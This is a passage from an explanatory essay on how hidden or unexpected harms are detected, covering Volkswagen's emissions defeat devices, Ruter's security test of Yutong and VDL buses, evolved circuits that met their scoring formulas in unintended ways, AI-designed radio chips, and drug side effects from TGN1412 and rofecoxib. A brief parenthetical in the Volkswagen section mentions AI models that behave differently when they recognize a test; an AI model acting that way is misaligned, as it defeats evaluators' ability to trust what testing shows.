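The EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation on September 18, 2015. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the notice covered 2.0-liter diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015, which emitted up to 40 times the limit. A second notice in November covered 3.0-liter cars that emitted up to nine times the limit. Together, the notices covered about 590,000 vehicles sold in the United States. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

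The researchers exposed the software by measuring the same pollutant under ordinary conditions. The xz backdoor needed a secret key to activate, but the cars' excess emissions were hidden only during the official test, so almost any normal drive would reveal them and a small sample of cars was enough. (AI models that behave differently when they recognize a test raise a similar problem.) The deception still lasted for years, partly because US rules required road tests for heavy vehicles but not for passenger cars.

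The road measurements showed a large discrepancy, but not whether bad engineering or deliberate cheating caused it. Volkswagen then admitted to cheating, and a later examination of the software showed how it worked.

### What the firmware contained

In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues analyzed such cars' *firmware*, the software stored in the engine's computer. The figures here come from notes on the paper in a jmason.ie blog post, *How they did it* (2017). The researchers used a tool called CurveDiff to analyze more than 900 firmware versions. They found a defeat device in 406, and in 333 it had at least one active profile for recognizing a test. In at least 268, recognizing a test affected exhaust gas recirculation, which sends some exhaust back into the engine to reduce nitrogen oxides.

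The other 73 versions contained the code but had no active profile. According to UC San Diego, whose researchers worked on the study, manufacturers turned the code on by entering specific parameters. A driving test could not reveal the code while it was turned off, so finding it required inspecting the firmware.

The steering-wheel check appeared in firmware for the Passat dated December 3, 2014, about seven months after the West Virginia report. Whoever maintained the defeat device was still improving its ability to distinguish laboratory tests from road driving.

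The researchers who read the firmware already knew that the cars recognized the test and which pollutant to trace. Most reviewers don't have that advantage, which is a limitation of reading firmware that road tests don't share. Even so, Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, concluded that testing on rollers "is just not enough anymore".

### What road tests can still miss

Europe had begun moving toward road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) combined the West Virginia data with European measurements, for a total of 15 diesel cars and 97 trips. Most of the European data came from members of a working group that was adding on-road tests to the approval process for new cars. In May 2017, Professional Engineering reported that these tests would apply to new cars sold from that September.

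The European Commission had also considered keeping the test in the laboratory but generating a random schedule of speeds each time. That would defeat software that recognizes a particular schedule, but not software that checks whether the steering wheel turns, because the wheel stays still while the car is on rollers, whatever the speed.

A road test removes both clues, but its result depends on the trip. Thompson and colleagues drove Vehicle B nearly 4,000 kilometers between Los Angeles and Seattle. It averaged about six times the limit, yet it was below the limit on flat stretches of highway with the cruise control at about 120 km/h. Vehicle B would have passed a test on those stretches alone, and Vehicle C would have passed a test without a mountain road. The European rules require a mixture of city, country and motorway driving, which helps, but they also restrict the temperatures and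 altitudes at which a trip is valid, so the test can miss emissions in other conditions.

A single trip can also miss an occasional event. On the long drive, Vehicle B cleaned its soot filter about every 756 kilometers. In the study's other measurements, the number of particles in the exhaust rose 100- to 1,000-fold during cleaning. If cleanings were always 756 kilometers apart, about one in ten 70-kilometer trips would include the start of one.

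A portable analyzer measures only the substances someone chose to measure. The West Virginia equipment covered nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide, unburned fuel and particles. Urea breaks down into ammonia in the exhaust. If Vehicle B had released large amounts of ammonia, these measurements wouldn't have shown it.

Software could conceivably detect a road test too. The equipment in Vehicle A weighed about 150 kilograms, and a car that can sense its load might use the extra weight to detect the test. Testing cars from the roadside would avoid this problem but give less control over how the driver behaves.

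### Two buses in a mine

An emissions test at least has a list of pollutants. In the summer of 2025, Ruter, the transport operator for Oslo and the neighboring district of Akershus, looked for a different kind of effect. It checked whether someone outside Norway could use a bus's digital connections to spy on passengers or stop the bus. Ruter says it runs half of Norway's public transport (Fortune, 2025).

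*ITS Norway mener* (Breivik and Tjomsland, 2026), a comment piece co-written by a member of the test project, says that the buses bought up to then had met every official requirement. But the authorities wrote those requirements when they took trust in suppliers for granted. Ruter evidently had some security requirements of its own, since it now promises "even stricter" ones.

Ruter tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. The test took place in a mine at Sandvika, where the rock blocked outside signals. Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’* reports that the testers disguised the test as a film shoot and that Ruter released the results on October 28, 2025.

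Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports mixed results. The cameras had no internet connection, so they couldn't send pictures to anyone. The VDL bus couldn't receive software updates over the air by itself, but the Yutong bus could. Yutong had direct access to its bus for updates and diagnostics, and this access reached the control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. The testers also found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong and other companies used, and the platform's provider fixed them.

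Ruter concluded that "in theory" Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter did not report anyone stopping a bus this way, during the test or in service. The test therefore found a way the manufacturer might interfere, but no hidden function designed for that purpose.

According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, Yutong rejected the conclusion and said that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not control of the vehicle. This is partly a promise about how Yutong uses its access. It conflicts with Ruter's findings only if Yutong also means that the connection can't reach the power system. Stopping a bus with an update would have shown that it can, but that test would probably have required Yutong's cooperation.

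The comparison between the two buses is also weaker evidence than it seems. Norway's bus employers objected in transport.no (2025) that a new European bus would have contained many of the same components as the Yutong. Norway's transport ministry says in Samferdselsdepartementet's *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026) that these weaknesses can affect all types of modern buses, regardless of where they come from or what powers them.

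### A known quantity and an unlisted effect

The West Virginia researchers ran an existing test under a wider range of conditions. They knew what to measure and had a legal limit to compare it with, so the result was clear before anyone knew the cause. Ruter had to decide which harms to look for, and chose surveillance and remote control. It found a connection, and whether that counts as a fault depends on how far the operator trusts the manufacturer. Operators want remote updates, which can fix a bus without taking it out of service.

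Measurements on ordinary roads worked well for the diesel cars but probably wouldn't have revealed a problem with the buses, because the buses behave normally when the manufacturer uses its access only for maintenance. Ruter had to examine what the connection could do, including things nobody had yet done with it.

Ruter's method would work less well on a bus with a deliberately concealed function. Places without satellite or mobile signals are unusual, so software could detect one as easily as Volkswagen's software detected that a car was on rollers. The results also apply only to the software on the bus that summer, and the next update could change it.

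Ruter responded by developing a firewall and delaying incoming signals, so that its staff can examine updates before they reach the bus. It said isolating the Yutong bus would be easy because the bus had only one connection to the outside. Some people took this to mean that removing the SIM card would be enough. Breivik and Tjomsland replied that the testers had never demonstrated this and had only suggested disconnecting the whole communications module. Signals can also enter a modern vehicle by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, and a hidden chip can function as a SIM card. They added that manufacturers encrypt their updates, which would limit what an operator can learn by intercepting one. More tests were due in autumn 2026.

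The number of buses at issue is growing. By August 2026, 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses came from China and Oslo had 76 more on order, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*. The ministry cites an estimate that, without new measures, about 60% of Norway's buses will by 2033 come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation. It considers a direct Chinese cyberattack on Chinese vehicles unlikely but thinks the risk could grow in a crisis, when Norway might need buses to evacuate civilians or move troops.

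On August 19, 2026, the ministry proposed guidance that would encourage public buyers to buy from several manufacturers and countries. It also proposed letting them buy buses that aren't emission-free where security requires it. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026) gives November 19 as the deadline for comments. The ministry wants to reduce dependence on single suppliers whatever further technical studies find, because weaknesses in vehicle software are hard to detect and updates keep changing it. Different models may well have different weaknesses, so a mixed fleet would make it harder for one attacker to stop every bus at once.

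## Circuits that work in ways their designers cannot explain

Ruter's testers could trace the Yutong bus's outside connection to the systems it reached. This kind of inspection is much harder when parts of a machine affect each other without being connected. Circuits with such interactions can arise when a computer searches for a design by trial and error. The search keeps designs that score well, even if the people running it can't explain why they work.

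### A tone detector from 5,000 generations

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, described an early example in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). He used a *field-programmable gate array*, a chip that users can turn into different circuits by loading new settings. Each cell on the chip performs a simple logical operation and connects to its four neighbors. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

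The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock or a few timing components, but Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a million nanoseconds.

Thompson left the design to a *genetic algorithm*, a search modeled on natural selection:

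1. Generate 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string onto the real chip and play it ten half-second tones, five of each kind, in random order.
3. Score the circuit on how much its output differs between the two kinds of tone.
4. Copy the best string unchanged. Make 49 new ones from parents chosen to favor high scores, often combining two parents and flipping about three bits.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new strings.

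If *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>10</sub> are the output voltages added up over the five 1 kHz tones and the five 10 kHz tones, the score is:

|*k*<sub>1</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>10</sub>*V*<sub>10</sub>| / 10

Thompson chose the constants *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>10</sub>, which are almost equal, so that a circuit that only copied its input would score zero. Without this adjustment, small measurement effects rewarded copying, and the search got stuck on circuits that copied. The scoring formula was the whole specification, and it set no requirements for how the circuit should work.

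The best of the random circuits held its output at 5 volts regardless of the input. By generation 3,500 the best circuit looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last rare errors disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. Tracing every path that led to the output eliminated about half of the cells and wires. Next, a program fixed cells at constant values one after another and undid any change that lowered the score. Only 32 cells mattered, but some of them had no path to the output. Fixing the result of one such cell disrupted the circuit badly, although no other cell received that result. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbors through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic fields.

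The program nearly missed a few of the cells because holding any one of them at a constant value lowered the score too little to detect. Holding them all constant had a noticeable effect, but Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch the occasional errors.

### Other temperatures and other chips

During the search, the chip's temperature stayed within five degrees of 31 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C, the output began to flicker during the higher tone. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output flickered during the lower tone.

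He also loaded the final 50 circuits into a different area of the same chip. The best one lost about 7% of its score, but another came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Thompson and Paul Layzell reported in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999) that the circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

Thompson and Layzell's analysis explained part of the mechanism. The circuit measures how long its input stays high, which is 500 microseconds for the lower tone and 50 for the higher one. Within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, every cell settles into a fixed state, and they could detect no activity until the input dropped. Yet the circuit responded correctly to the length of the pulse within 200 nanoseconds of the drop. They guessed that an electric charge was slowly building up or leaking away somewhere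 on the chip, but they couldn't find it. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate components worked. They did explain how the unconnected cells affect the circuit. These cells slightly alter the signal delays in neighboring wires, where the delays are critical.

### An oscillator that picked up radio

Thompson's circuit did its intended job, though it met its specification in an unexpected way. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that scored well but did not do what was intended. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. He used ten transistors on a board of programmable switches, without the capacitors that normally provide the timing.

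Random combinations of transistors almost never oscillate, so a search that rewarded only oscillation would have had nothing to build on. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise. For signals above 60 Hz, the score was:

*a* + *k* × (*f*<sub>min</sub> / *f*<sub>max</sub>) × (*f*<sub>target</sub> − |*f*<sub>target</sub> − *f*|)

Here *a* is the signal's strength, *f* its average frequency and *k* a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, so it is largest when the signal is steady. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is 25 kHz.

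Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits had high scores but didn't oscillate stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, with metal tracks on the circuit board serving as the aerial. These signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to score well. The formula rewards the right kind of signal regardless of its source, and nobody had thought to require that the circuit generate it.

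Checking the circuits' output on an oscilloscope exposed this failure, but the same check could also mislead. In earlier experiments, some circuits had used the oscilloscope as a path for current and stopped working when someone unplugged it. A simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope worked, which confirmed the explanation. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after being reloaded, whether the iron was on or off, but not if the board's switches were set in a different order. Before these failures, a tester would have had no reason to test for the effect of a soldering iron.

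Bird and Layzell point out that a search in simulation can exploit only the effects that somebody programmed into the simulation. They saw this as a limitation because they wanted circuits to discover new senses, but it helps someone who has to check a design. If the simulation doesn't include nearby computers, a circuit designed in it can't have scored well by using their radio signals, although the manufactured circuit might still pick them up.

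### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Designers of radio chips now usually search for designs in simulation. These chips send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellites. At high frequencies, the shape of the metal on the chip determines how a signal passes through it. Designers describe this behavior by the *scattering response*, which is how much of a signal entering at one connection leaves at each of the others, at each frequency. Calculating it is slow because it requires solving the equations of electromagnetism for the whole shape.

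*Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), from a group at Princeton University, replaces most of these calculations with a neural network that predicts the response of any flat metal pattern, so a search can try many patterns quickly. The group used this method to design the output network of an amplifier, and the resulting pattern looks almost arbitrary. The amplifier delivered roughly 47 to 89 milliwatts between 30 and 94 GHz, an unusually wide range. According to Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss*, the group has had such circuits manufactured, and some outperform those designed by experienced engineers. People still choose the overall circuit in which the AI designs the metal patterns.

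Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California design chips with a search program that doesn't use machine learning, as Gruet (2026) explains in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*. The program divides up to seven layers of metal into tiny squares and starts from a simple shape such as a spiral. It adds or removes one square, runs a full simulation and keeps the change only if performance improves. A commercial foundry has made the chips, and the amplifiers on them exceeded 30% power efficiency. Chenna said that "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work". Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, can't explain why the program's designs are better than his own.

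The USC designers know much more about their chips than Thompson knew about his circuit. His simulation did not reproduce the real circuit's behavior, so it left out some physical effect. The USC program found its designs in simulation, so known physics accounts for their predicted performance, but the designers lack a simpler account of why one pattern of squares works better than another. They can still use the simulator to predict what would happen if a square were missing or the frequency changed, as long as it models the relevant effects.

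### How designers verify the patterns

Using a neural network in place of the simulator adds another source of error. *End-to-End Neural Modeling of EM Response and Design Performance* (Mao, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports a network that accounts for over 98% of the variation in almost every quantity it predicts. But a search favors the layouts that the network scores highest, including any it overrates. Suppose a network badly overrates one layout in 100,000. A test on 1,000 random layouts would probably include no overrated ones, but a search through ten million would come across about 100, and their inflated scores would put them near the top.

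*MOTIF-RF* (2025) compares two networks for designing on-chip transformers, which are pairs of coils that pass signals between circuits. The search met its target when it used the network with an average prediction error of about 0.01. The other network, with an error of about 0.04, predicted good performance for a design that failed in a full simulation.

*K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason such errors are hard to avoid. Adding a single square of metal to one of the paper's layouts substantially changed how much signal got through, and neural networks tend to smooth over sudden changes like this. The paper's method therefore runs the full simulator several times during the design process and again at the end.

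Many different layouts can have nearly the same response over a limited range of frequencies and a limited set of connections. Checking them against a specification that covers only those frequencies and connections won't tell them apart, but they may behave differently at other frequencies or affect a neighboring circuit differently. The search selects for fewer side effects only if somebody includes them in the score.

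A full simulation can also fail to match the manufactured chip's behavior. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026), which applies similar methods to circuit boards, states that its results are not sufficient validation for manufacture or safety-critical use. It also calls for expert review, manufacturing checks and physical measurements.

### What an explanation is for

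A circuit isn't dangerous just because no one can explain how it works. Thompson's tone detector could produce the wrong output, but its strange mechanism didn't enable it to do anything worse. The USC chips are amplifiers and filters. Hashemi can't say why they work so well, but that isn't evidence that they do harm.

Measurement can also put an upper bound on some of a circuit's effects, even if nobody can explain how the circuit works. An amplifier, whatever its layout, can't keep emitting more power than it receives from its supply and its input, so measuring both gives an upper limit on its total emissions across all frequencies. This limit does little to rule out harms that need hardly any power, such as the secret-key leak that Becker and colleagues built into an encryption circuit.

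Most measurements, however, apply only to the conditions under which they were made, and an explanation of how the circuit works helps engineers choose which conditions to test. If 30 features of a circuit's surroundings can each be in one of two states, there are more than a billion combinations. Engineers who know that only three of the 30 can affect the circuit need just eight tests. Without that knowledge, they can test only a sample of the combinations, and their list may omit the feature that matters, as anyone testing Layzell's oscillators would have omitted the soldering iron.

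A partial explanation of a circuit can be enough to answer a particular question about it. Thompson's search tested each circuit for only five seconds, so it could have selected one that misbehaves after a month. A longer test would have left the same doubt about any period beyond it. But Thompson and Layzell showed that the whole circuit returns to a fixed state every time the input goes high. They concluded that long-term misbehavior was very unlikely, although they still didn't know how the circuit measured time.

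Engineers can also use general knowledge to choose sensible tests. Thompson knew that temperature, supply voltage and small differences between chips affect the timing of any circuit. He proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and voltages, and acknowledged that this couldn't cover every combination. Such tests are a good defense against familiar influences, but they would not have included the soldering iron.

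An explanation of how a circuit works can also be incomplete. Processor designers understood how their chips were meant to work, but this gave them little reason to look for leaks in the timing of memory reads, so the Meltdown flaw went unnoticed for years.

Conventional design avoids part of the problem by limiting how components can interact. Engineers divide a circuit into modules and often use a clock to control when signals may change, so that they can understand each module separately. This rules out the tricks that made Thompson's circuit so small. According to Electronics For You, the Princeton group's software offers a similar choice. One mode looks for the best performance, while another gives up some performance for more traditional layouts, which engineers can more easily analyze and debug.

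## Off-target effects of drugs, and surveillance after approval

Circuit designers can limit how components interact, but drug designers have to work with the body as it is. Most drugs are meant to act on one kind of protein, the drug's *target*. In the body, the drug also comes into contact with thousands of other proteins, and it may act on some of those too, which is called an *off-target effect*. The antihistamine Seldane relieved hay fever by blocking a receptor for histamine, but it could also block a channel in heart muscle. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham, then a drug safety official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists Seldane among the drugs that left the US market because they caused irregular heartbeats and deaths.

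Off-target effects are normal. Maciag and Karamyan (2025), in *The Missing Enzymes*, cite estimates that the average small-molecule drug, a category that includes most pills, acts on about 6 to 12 proteins. Developers can't test every protein in every kind of patient, so they combine searches for known harms with tests that could reveal harm of any kind.

### Screening for known harms

Early in development, a laboratory tests the new molecule against a panel of proteins linked to side effects of earlier drugs. Each protein is tested separately, often in living cells, to see whether the molecule binds to it or changes its activity. *An Ultra-Long-Acting Buprenorphine Prodrug Ion-Pair for Opioid Use Disorder*, for example, used a commercial panel of 78 proteins and counted a change of more than 50% in either direction as meaningful. A hit may not matter if it occurs only at concentrations far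 above those in patients' blood. If it does matter, the developer can alter the molecule or drop it.

In 2012, Bowes and colleagues at AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis and Pfizer proposed a panel of 44 proteins, including 24 receptors, eight ion channels and six enzymes. *Challenging the status quo* describes the list as the four companies' collective experience and notes that 30 of the proteins are relevant to the heart and blood vessels.

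Regulators let developers choose most of the off-target tests. According to Maciag and Karamyan, the only one that both the FDA and its European counterpart require for every new drug is for hERG, the channel that Seldane blocked. This channel lets potassium out of heart muscle cells, which helps them reset after each beat. Blocking it can cause a fatal heart rhythm disturbance. Drugs that act on the brain also need tests on proteins associated with drug abuse.

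Panels have grown since 2012. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a typical size of about 70 to 200 proteins in *Safetyome and specialized panels for over 3,000 phenotypes*. Companies' panels may still differ substantially. *The state of the art in secondary pharmacology* (2024), which draws on an industry survey, discusses proteins that most panels omit despite their known links to harm.

Liu and colleagues, who work at Johnson & Johnson, looked for candidates more systematically. They combined nine databases on human genetics and drugs, and found 11,713 proteins linked to problems in 22 organ systems. A panel of 200 would cover less than 2% of them. Many of the links may be weak, since more than half come from a single database. The researchers propose a core panel of 500.

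Habit also influences which proteins developers currently test. Maciag and Karamyan examined 85 papers that tested new molecules on at least 30 proteins. Enzymes other than kinases (a large family that drug developers usually treat separately) made up only 11% of the proteins tested, and 19 of the papers tested none, yet these enzymes account for 31% of the targets of approved small-molecule drugs. Developers most often tested the six enzymes that Bowes and colleagues had recommended, while most of the others appeared in only one or a few papers.

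Some entries on the panels may not predict harm well either. *A preclinical secondary pharmacology resource illuminates target-adverse drug reaction associations* (2023) reports tests of 1,958 drugs in 200 assays. Major reviews had linked particular proteins to side effects, but 64% of those links were not statistically significant in these data. Some of them may be real but too weak to detect, especially if few drugs act on the protein.

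### Tests that can reveal any harm

Animal tests can reveal harm without a list of proteins to check. Researchers give animals repeated doses, watch their behavior, test their blood and later examine their organs. If a drug damages the liver, researchers may see the damage without knowing which protein is responsible. But the harm has to occur in that species, during the study and in an observable form.

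Human trials usually have three phases. In phase 1, researchers give increasing doses to a small number of people, often healthy volunteers. In phase 2, they look for signs that the drug works in patients, and in phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or another treatment in a larger group. Throughout the trials, doctors record medical problems, expected or not. A molecule designed by AI has to pass the same trials.

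Rare harms can still escape notice. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance of including at least one case, by the calculation in the first section. A single case might not raise suspicion of the drug, because liver failure has other causes, and the chance of seeing at least two is under 4%. By the rule of three, a trial would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of at least one case. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients, according to the medical news outlet MDedge, so their chance of including a case is less than 10%.

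Most of these trials also follow patients for six months or less, so they would miss a harm that takes a year to develop, even if it affected every patient.

### Six volunteers and TGN1412

TGN1412, an antibody from the company TeGenero, caused a harm that was both common and rapid. It targeted CD28, a receptor on immune cells called T cells. A T cell normally needs signals through both its main receptor and CD28 to multiply, but TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 alone. TeGenero hoped it would mainly increase the number of *regulatory* T cells, which restrain the immune system, and so treat diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis.

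*TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) describes the tests that came first. The antibody bound to CD28 but not to two closely related receptors. TeGenero chose monkeys for the safety tests because it believed the outer part of their CD28 was identical to the human version. The monkeys tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. Some had a moderate rise in *cytokines*, the substances immune cells use to signal to one another, but they didn't become ill.

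On March 13, 2006, at a private trial unit in London, six healthy men received an anti-CD28 antibody and two received a placebo. The dose of the antibody was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one 500th of the dose found safe in animals. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*, report that all six men given the antibody had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with injured lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, although two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

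An expert group appointed by the British government found no evidence that the antibody had anything other than an "on target" effect, according to Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*. It activated the receptor it was designed to activate, with far more violent results than anyone intended. Testing it against every other protein in the body would therefore not have revealed the danger.

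Later laboratory work suggested why the monkeys had stayed healthy. In people, CD28 is found on a type of T cell that responds quickly to threats the body has met before. The monkeys' T cells of this type lack CD28, so TGN1412 couldn't activate them. Comparing the two species' receptors had not revealed this difference.

Standard tests on human white blood cells had not revealed the danger either. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* describes new tests in which researchers fixed the antibody in place before exposing the cells to it. The cells then released large amounts of cytokines. Developers can now use such tests on similar antibodies, but the researchers who devised them already knew which reaction to look for.

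Attarwala notes that TeGenero's own trial documents mentioned a possible cytokine reaction, and that a few patients given other antibodies had already had one. But the tests for this reaction used animals and methods that couldn't detect it.

### How the volunteers' dose was chosen

*Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, a set of slides by Sims on the European Medicines Agency's website, compares the usual way of calculating a first dose with one that would have given a much lower dose. The usual method starts from the highest dose that did not harm the animals, which was 50 milligrams per kilogram. Adjusting for the difference in body size gives 16 milligrams per kilogram for a person. Dividing this by a safety factor of 160, far more than the usual minimum of 10, gives the 0.1 milligrams per kilogram that the men received.

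The other method asks how much of the target the drug would occupy. If *C* is the concentration of the drug and *K* is the concentration at which it occupies half of the receptors, then:

fraction occupied ≈ *C* / (*C* + *K*)

The dose for a 70-kilogram man was 7 milligrams, which is 18.7 nanomoles per liter when spread through 2.5 liters of blood plasma. *K* was 1.88, so the first dose would have occupied about 90% of the receptors. Sims considers that potentially acceptable for a drug that blocks a receptor, but suggests less than 10% for one that activates CD28. A dose that low would have been about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, a hundredth of what the men received.

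Starting at that low dose would probably have caused a milder reaction or none. But as Sims points out, the doses in such a trial eventually reach the range where the drug is active, so a low starting dose helps only if the researchers increase it slowly and stop at the first sign of trouble.

The infusions began 10 minutes apart, which gave the trial staff little chance to stop. The last of the eight men started 70 minutes after the first, and the severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after each man's infusion. Attarwala reports that the first man was already unwell when the last treated man received the drug. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, the expert group recommended giving the first dose of such drugs to one person and waiting before treating anyone else. Under that rule, one man would probably have fallen ill instead of six.

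### Rofecoxib and a harm that was already common

With TGN1412, the cause was obvious because all six treated men became critically ill within a day and the two on placebo didn't. The harm from rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, was much harder to recognize.

Rofecoxib was supposed to avoid the stomach ulcers and bleeding that older anti-inflammatory painkillers can cause. Those drugs block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, while rofecoxib mainly blocks COX-2. It did cause fewer stomach problems, but Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, explain that blocking COX-2 could itself harm the heart and blood vessels, for instance by raising blood pressure. If so, this harm too came from the drug's action on its intended target.

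An early warning came from the VIGOR trial, in which 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either a high dose of rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. Rofecoxib roughly halved the number of serious stomach and bowel problems. But *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that 0.5% of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 20 people on rofecoxib and four on naproxen.

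The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The investigators suggested that naproxen was protective, but it would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks to explain the whole difference. That seems implausible, although chance could account for part of the gap because there were so few cases. The FDA received the results in June 2000, but the drug's label carried no warning about heart attacks and strokes until April 2002. Graham testified that the label change did not affect how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

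Stronger evidence came from APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel. Its organizers had also planned to monitor heart problems, and this time they compared the drug with a placebo. Bresalier and colleagues report that 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. The rate, adjusted for the time each person spent in the trial, was 1.92 times as high with rofecoxib (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Ten people died in each group. The trial ended early on September 30, 2004, and Merck withdrew the drug.

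An ordinary doctor could hardly have noticed this difference. In APPROVe, there were 1.50 events per 100 patients a year among those taking rofecoxib and 0.78 among those not taking it. A doctor with 50 similar patients would see one event about every 16 months if they all took the drug, and one about every 31 months if none did. Each patient who had an event would look like any other person in late middle age with heart disease.

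A small increase in a common illness can also do more harm than a rare but striking reaction. If a million people take a drug that causes liver failure in one in 10,000, there will be 100 cases, and doctors may well suspect the drug. If a million people take a drug that raises their annual risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.5%, there will be 5,000 extra heart attacks a year, but 10,000 would have happened anyway, and nobody can tell which ones the drug caused.

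### How many people rofecoxib harmed

Estimates of the total harm differ greatly for the same reason. Graham told a US Senate committee that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30% to 40% of those affected had probably died. He got this range by applying the risks in VIGOR and APPROVe to the drug's users. His study with Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider, led to an estimate of nearly 28,000, which he called extremely conservative. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that his superior at the FDA disputed his estimates at the hearing.

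In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) mention a potential 1.3 million extra events worldwide. The figure comes from multiplying more than 80 million users by the excess of 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients in APPROVe. It is probably too high, because patients in that trial took rofecoxib for 2.4 years on average and many ordinary users presumably took it for much less.

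### Voluntary reports

After approval, regulators rely on *post-market surveillance*, the collection of reports and records of harm while a drug is in general use. Its main source is voluntary reports from doctors and patients who suspect a drug has caused harm. Anyone can report any kind of problem, so the reports can reveal harms nobody predicted. But Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported.

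Regulators also seldom know exactly how many people took the drug, so they can't turn the reports into a rate of harm. Instead, they look for *disproportion*, which means that one problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. A simple measure is:

ratio = (share of this drug's reports that mention the problem) / (share of other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose a new drug has 500 reports. Ten of them (2%) mention liver failure, compared with 0.1% of reports for other drugs, so the ratio is 20, which is a strong signal. Another 25 (5%) mention heart attacks, compared with 3% for other drugs, so the ratio is only 1.7. A common rule of thumb requires a ratio of at least 2 and at least three reports, so liver failure would attract attention and heart attacks would not, even though more reports mention heart attacks.

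Investigators use the ratio to decide what to examine more closely, but a high ratio doesn't prove harm. A drug for elderly patients will attract reports of heart attacks even if the drug is harmless, and news about a suspected problem can prompt more people to report it.

### Health records

Health records avoid some of these problems because they include patients whose doctors never suspected a side effect. Researchers can link prescriptions to later illnesses and compare people who took a drug with similar people who didn't. Graham's Kaiser study did this for rofecoxib and a rival drug, celecoxib. *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS* summarizes its final results, which covered 8,143 cases of serious heart disease. The odds of such disease were 1.47 times as high with ordinary doses of rofecoxib as with celecoxib, and 3.58 times as high with larger doses. The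 study also found no sign that naproxen protected the heart, which undermined the use of that effect to explain VIGOR's results.

By then, however, rofecoxib had been on sale for about five years. Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested whether British records could have revealed the harm sooner. They used two methods on patients who had taken rofecoxib at some point:

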